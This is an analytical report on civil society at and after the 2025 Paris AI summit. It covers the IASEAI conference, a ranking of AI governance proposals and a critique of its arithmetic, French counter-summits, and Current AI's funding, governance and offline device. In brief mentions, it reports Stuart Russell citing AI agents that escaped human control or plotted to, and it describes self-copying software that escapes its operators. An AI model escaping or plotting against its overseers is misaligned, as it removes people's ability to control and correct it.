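*IASEAI '25* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American group that favoured regulation, criticises the conference for having "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". It argues that the debate has to include people who doubt the need for rules because they worry about competitiveness or national security, or distrust government oversight. One such sceptic, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval" at the AI, Science and Society conference in the Paris region that same week. Forrester also found the businesses that buy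 AI "conspicuously absent" from the conference at the OECD, although they could press suppliers for safer products.

The criticism is fair on whether to regulate, but the speakers differed more than it suggests on what regulation is for. Stiglitz and Ressa did not describe the same danger as Tegmark. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, was impressed by how seriously people at the side events discussed present-day harms.

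IASEAI held its second conference in February 2026, again in Paris, with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), Russell told them that AI systems' behaviour and test results were producing "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act. His examples included AI agents that escaped human control or plotted to. The leaders had already met in Delhi a few days earlier. The association had grown to more than 2,000 members, and in July 2026 Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) listed a second grant of $1.95 million.

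### The citizens' morning

On 7 February, the French Digital Council held a public debate called "IA : la voie citoyenne" ("AI: the citizen path") with the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly of unions, employers and associations that advises the French government and parliament. According to Renaissance Numérique, which sent two representatives, participants debated how to make AI more democratic and what was keeping citizens out of the main decisions. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, attended.

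The citizen consultation's organisers presented their results, which covered automated public services. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council presented three opinions it had recently adopted, on AI in the general interest, on employment and labour, and on the environment.

These opinions carry a different kind of authority from votes on an online platform, because the council's members represent organisations, and unions and employers have to negotiate a text before the assembly votes on it. That makes an opinion slower to produce and probably less pointed, but a minister can tell who supports it. The main audience is the French state, though, and the other governments at the summit had no particular reason to read these opinions.

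### From 61 contributors to a list of ten

Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society held the workshop "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society" on the morning of 11 February to turn discussion into a list of demands. They ran it with Wikimedia France, the Avaaz Foundation, Connected by Data, Digihumanism and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Nearly 100 experts took part in person or online. They heard about people harmed by AI, ways to evaluate how companies manage risk, and the role African civil society could play in coordinating governance.

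Participants then named gaps in AI governance and typed in proposals to fill them. According to Jeanmaire and colleagues, the organisers condensed submissions from 61 people into 15 proposals, and later merged these into 10 to make voting easier. From 15 to 25 February they circulated the 10 proposals through civil society networks, and 44 organisations ranked them.

Each organisation's first choice received 10 points, its second 9, and so on down to 1. The score is the average across all organisations.

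| Proposal | Score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, and checks on safety commitments with penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
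| Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| Large "AI for Good" projects in health, climate and education | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections in AI governance | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

Among respondents at an event about empowering civil society, a stronger role for civil society came fifth and holding more summits came last. They apparently cared more about getting enforceable rules than about who would help write them.

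The scores do not support the "overwhelming consensus" for legally binding measures that Jeanmaire and colleagues report. An organisation that ranks all ten proposals gives out 55 points (10 for its first choice, 9 for its second and so on), so with complete rankings the averages would also add up to 55. They add up to 48.8, so some respondents must have left proposals unranked, and those proposals earned no points from them. The shortfall of about six points per organisation would result if everyone had skipped their bottom three, or if about ten of the 44 had ranked only a top three and the rest had ranked everything. A low score can therefore mean that many organisations disliked a proposal or that many did not get as far as ranking it.

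Average ranks are also a poor measure of agreement. A proposal that half the organisations put first and half put last would score 5.5, and so would one that everybody put in the middle. If all 44 organisations ranked the red lines, the average position was between third and fourth. With so few respondents, a gap of a point or less between two proposals could easily be chance, even in a random sample. Red lines clearly beat summits, by four points, but led audits by only 0.73.

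The respondents were anonymous and were not a random sample. They described themselves as representing civil society organisations, think tanks or academic institutions. Outsiders cannot check where they were based, whether several worked for the same organisation, or how many already had ties to the organisers. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was modest and call the ranking a starting point.

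The winner's broad wording may also have helped it. "High-risk or uncontrollable" systems could include both facial recognition in the street and software that copies itself to escape its operators, so a digital rights group and an AI safety group could both put red lines first while disagreeing about where to draw them. Russell, whom Jeanmaire and colleagues quote, wanted the lines to cover both what people do with AI and how AI systems behave, and wanted developers to have to prove that their systems would stay within them.

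Campaigners still found the ranking useful. In September 2025 a group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an international agreement. An article about it on the OECD's AI policy site lists "a civil society poll", almost certainly this one, among the signs of a growing international consensus, but does not mention that the poll had 44 respondents.

### Those who refused the premise

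The workshop's organisers wanted better access to summits and firmer results from them, but other French groups thought taking part would lend support to a project they opposed. On 10 February, while the forum was under way at the Grand Palais, the philosopher Éric Sadin and the SNJ held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde. Speakers included people whose work generative AI was already changing, such as journalists, translators and teachers. Sadin has long argued that generative AI takes over faculties people need to exercise, like writing and judgement. On that view, retraining schemes and ethical charters don't address the problem, because they accept the replacement as a given.

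Hiatus, a coalition of French organisations that includes the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, published its manifesto the same week. The coalition objects to the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes, to worsening conditions at work, and to automated surveillance and decisions in public services. It rejects the idea that AI's spread is inevitable, and demands democratic control over the technology and drastic limits on its use.

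Both groups had reason to think that the summit would not discuss their question. CSIS interprets the "action" in the summit's title as the adoption of AI, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment at the event. A debate about how to share the benefits of AI leaves little room for people who doubt that AI should spread at all. The votes on stopping AI in the citizen consultation had shown that more than a tiny minority held this view.

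By February, these groups had little influence over the text to lose by staying away. Hiatus demands drastic limits on AI, and deciding which uses to allow is a harder problem. Participants in the consultation had readily accepted AI for diagnosing illness, so the coalition needs a way to distinguish that use from the automated welfare checks it opposes.

Other groups wanted ordinary people to help make such choices. PAIRS, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, brought together people who study or organise public involvement in AI. The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance applied the same idea to international decisions. Its successor in 2026 was a proposed citizens' track, which would give the public a place in the summit process.

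Knott listed several of the week's side events and asked how their content could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders". The Paris summit had no procedure for that. CSIS observed that while companies and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

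## What is Current AI, and what has it done since?

Current AI is a non-profit that funds and builds AI tools for anyone to use. It grew out of the summit's working group on public interest AI, and the French government and a group of foundations and companies launched it on 11 February 2025. Most of the ideas exchanged at the side events had no funding, and Current AI was the main exception. The Future Society's scorecard lists it among the summit's successes.

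In Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the partners promised to widen access to datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. They also promised to invest in open-source tools and infrastructure, support audits of AI systems, and develop ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, thought that a shortage of data held back public interest AI more than a shortage of computing power, according to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025). A model that helps to cure cancer or analyse government policy needs information that is often not on the internet. Governments hold much of this information and could collect more, but they would have to share it without exposing anyone's private details. Tisné also wanted to support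 small models built for particular jobs, because they are easier to check for bias and tend to use less energy.

President Macron's statement in the release instead emphasized that Current AI would give its partners computing power as well as data, and would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". These aims compete for the same budget. The initial $400 million could pay for a lot of dataset work but relatively little computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said a week earlier that it planned about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, or roughly $400 million every two days.

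### Tisné's overlapping roles

Tisné, the summit's envoy for public interest AI, led the working group behind Current AI. Kahn confirms that while he was envoy, he was also chief executive of AI Collaborative, which is one of Current AI's funders and part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Tisné has since become chair of Current AI's board, according to the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques.

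Tisné held these positions openly, and there was a practical case for combining them. France had less than a year to prepare, and an envoy who already worked in philanthropy could bring in other foundations quickly. Bouverot and the steering committee also ranked above him. But he represented a prospective donor while collecting the working group's ideas, so a member who preferred a publicly owned body to a donor-funded one would have had to persuade someone with a stake in the decision.

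### Who promised what

Current AI also issued a longer version of the release that sorts its backers into four groups.

| Group | Members | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners | French government; AI Collaborative; Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations; Google; Salesforce | Money towards the initial $400 million |
| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Political support; only France is also a core partner |
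| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | Support, with no amounts given |
| Champions | 11 technology executives and investors, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Arthur Mensch of Mistral | Their names in support |

According to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French government contributed €100 million. That is about a quarter of the $400 million. Neither version of the release breaks down the rest by funder, so Google's and Salesforce's shares are unclear. Kahn takes the word "supporters" to mean that those companies committed less than the core partners.

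The role of other governments is also unclear. The release attributes some of the $400 million to "other leading governments", but France is the only government among the core partners. The others "committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest", which may mean only that they endorsed it. Their number also varies by source. One version of the release lists eight governments and the other ten, while Euronews (2025) counts eleven and includes Slovakia, possibly in place of Slovenia. The list of nine country partners fits Kahn's account of France and eight others.

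Governments also made a political commitment in the Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest, which accompanied the summit. The charter is a statement of principles separate from the summit declaration, and it did not create its own fund.

Current AI aims to raise "a total of $2.5 billion" over five years, according to the release, and the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* uses the same wording. That total includes the first $400 million, so Current AI still had $2.1 billion to raise at its launch. Some accounts instead describe the $2.5 billion as additional to the $400 million.

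Current AI's published total has barely changed since. It described itself as backed by "over $400 million" in July 2025, and a year later Stanciuc reported that commitments "now top $400m". By then 17 of the 60 months had passed, so reaching the target by February 2030 would take an average of nearly $50 million in new commitments a month. The original schedule looks optimistic, but Current AI could still succeed, since large donors may be waiting for results before they commit more.

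Stanciuc also writes that the group aims to "mobilise" $2.5 billion, rather than "raise" it, the word used in the release. This may just be a journalist's word choice, but in development finance, money "mobilised" often includes what partners themselves spend on joint projects. If Current AI counted that way, it could meet the target with far less money under its own control.

All these figures are promises. Stanciuc reported in July 2026 that Current AI had "just started spending". It had clearly spent some money before then, since its engineers had a prototype to show in February, but most of the $400 million had evidently not reached any project 17 months after the launch.

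### A slow start, and no seat for rights groups

Part of the delay came from building an organisation. Current AI announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir started in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, according to her *Biography*. Before that she founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for education. MIT Solve reports that littleBits products reached tens of thousands of schools before the company's sale in 2019.

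Bdeir described Current AI's work at a session of the Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). Its staff and a partner organisation look for a gap in technology that matters to both of them, build something to fill it, and release the result as a public good. Separately, Current AI makes grants to people already doing such work. This goes beyond the plan Kahn described in February 2025, which was for a foundation that would make grants. An organisation that builds its own products can move faster and set an example, but it also has to decide when to fund its own engineers rather than outside applicants.

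She described Current AI as a partnership between philanthropy, government and the private sector. Foundations are part of civil society in the broad sense, but they take part as funders. Her description leaves out rights groups, unions and the people who would use the tools, and the launch release does not list them as a category of partner either. The release lists "public engagement" among the things Current AI will promote, and the MacArthur Foundation's version uses the stronger phrase "public oversight". Both phrases refer to AI systems in general and give the public no say over Current AI's own grants.

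This is less open than the working group, whose members could at least comment on plans. A few board seats for organisations that give no money, or an outside panel to review grants, would have kept some of that openness. Donors will reasonably want some control over their money, and a fund doesn't need a group as large as the working group to approve each grant.

### The device shown in Delhi

Current AI's first joint product was a handheld device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Its partner on the device was Bhashini, the Indian government's programme for AI in Indian languages. The two were already in talks when Bdeir arrived, and the engineers then built the prototype in five or six weeks. The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma* gives the device's name as Sunno Sutra.

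The main application is for people with impaired vision. A user presses a button and asks about their surroundings, and the device takes a photograph. Four steps follow, all on the device:

1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A large language model works out an answer from the question and the photograph.
4. The translation model puts the answer back into the user's language, and a speech model reads it aloud.

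The device supports 22 Indian languages. On stage it answered a question in Hindi, then one in English about chocolate bars, whose brands it identified correctly. To fit the models onto the device, Bhashini's engineers stored their numbers less precisely. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said that his team had avoided any loss. A few questions are too small a test to confirm that, particularly for the smaller languages. Bhashini had to send translators into the field to create text for languages with little digital material, and its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, acknowledged that the data were still insufficient.

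Bdeir started with hardware to give developers an open alternative to devices controlled by large companies. Those companies sell a device and then let start-ups build services for it. The start-ups come to depend on the device, and its maker gains control over everything built on it. She cited the iPhone as an example and feared that smart glasses and home robots would repeat the pattern. The prototype still relies on a large company, because it runs on a processing platform from Nvidia, the American chip company. Andrew Tergis, its lead engineer, said that the software could run on other platforms.

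The device's treatment of culture is harder to defend. Bdeir wanted to extend Current AI's work on language into "cultural preservation as a whole", partly because her own family speaks Arabic but writes messages in English, since Arabic voice recognition was never good enough. The device would help with that problem. But it translates every question into English before the language model answers, so the user gets an answer in their own language that still draws on whatever the model learned in training.

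At the same session, Abhishek Singh, who ran the Delhi summit, described a case where this would matter. In a film about data labellers in the Indian state of Jharkhand, a young woman marks a worm as harmless because she knows from her local forest that it eats only dying leaves. Her manager insists it is a pest. A model trained on the manager's answer would give bad advice in all 22 languages. Stanciuc illustrates Current AI's purpose with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant. That farmer needs the labeller's knowledge as much as a translation.

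Collecting such knowledge raises the question of who may use it. Bouverot told the session that communities benefit when AI represents their culture, while artists object to companies training models on their work without permission or payment. She suggested letting living artists refuse and using historical material more freely, but admitted she had no full solution. Tisné said that, as he understood it, Māori communities in New Zealand regard information about their culture as part of the culture itself. On that view, an open dataset that anyone can copy may be a loss even if nobody profits from it. Current AI promised both openness and wider access to data, and it will sometimes have to choose between them.

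After the demonstration, the partners invited developers to build on the device through an innovation challenge, apparently the one later called Vyoma. Bhashini committed $110,000 to it. The challenge gives Current AI a cheap way to find uses its own staff wouldn't think of, from crop advice to toys that keep children's data off company servers. It isn't yet clear that the device can be made affordable, and Bdeir herself listed its cost, size and battery life among the things to improve.

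### Google and Salesforce as funders

Bdeir argues that a technology that will change everyone's life needs "a public alternative", free to all like the World Wide Web. Google and Salesforce, which sell AI, help fund Current AI. Stanciuc quotes Bdeir's answer to TechCrunch, "They're not investors, they're funders", meaning that they expect no financial return.

Bdeir's answer addresses profit from Current AI itself but not funders' other interests. Google could gain from new public datasets, as any developer could, and from being seen to support an alternative to its own products. Donors could also influence Current AI without giving any instructions, because it still has some $2 billion to raise and has reason to avoid upsetting the companies most able to give it. The risk is smallest in projects like the Bhashini device and greatest in auditing, where a good grant might pay for researchers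 to expose faults in a funder's product. Publishing each funder's share and keeping donors out of decisions about audits would be a better answer than Bdeir's.

Refusing company money also makes it harder to compete. Bdeir told the Delhi session that an alternative has to match the dominant companies' financial scale and ambition to have a chance. Even $2.5 billion over five years is far below Alphabet's budget, and the gap would be wider without corporate donors. Current AI has a better chance in work that large companies neglect, such as Tisné's datasets and small models, where modest sums achieve more.

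ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), another non-profit launched at the summit, also has backing from large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. It provides free, open-source software that helps online platforms find, review and report harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse. The conflict of interest is milder there, because the companies and the public both want such material removed, and small platforms can rarely afford to build the tools themselves.

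Creative Commons welcomed investment in public interest AI but warned that philanthropy cannot replace public money. Current AI's finances support this concern. France is the only government named as a funder, and its €100 million is less than a thousandth of the €109 billion of mostly private AI investment announced at the same summit. A public data service also needs funding for as long as people rely on it, and foundations can change their priorities at any time.

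Access Now had complained about the summit's invitations, but it also welcomed Current AI and asked it to fund digital rights groups. Such grants would suit the fund's promised work on accountability, since these groups already investigate how AI systems affect people. They could also reduce the dependence on technology companies' money that Renaissance Numérique had identified. A company has less influence over the groups that criticise it when it gives through a pooled fund, provided it has no say in who receives the grants.
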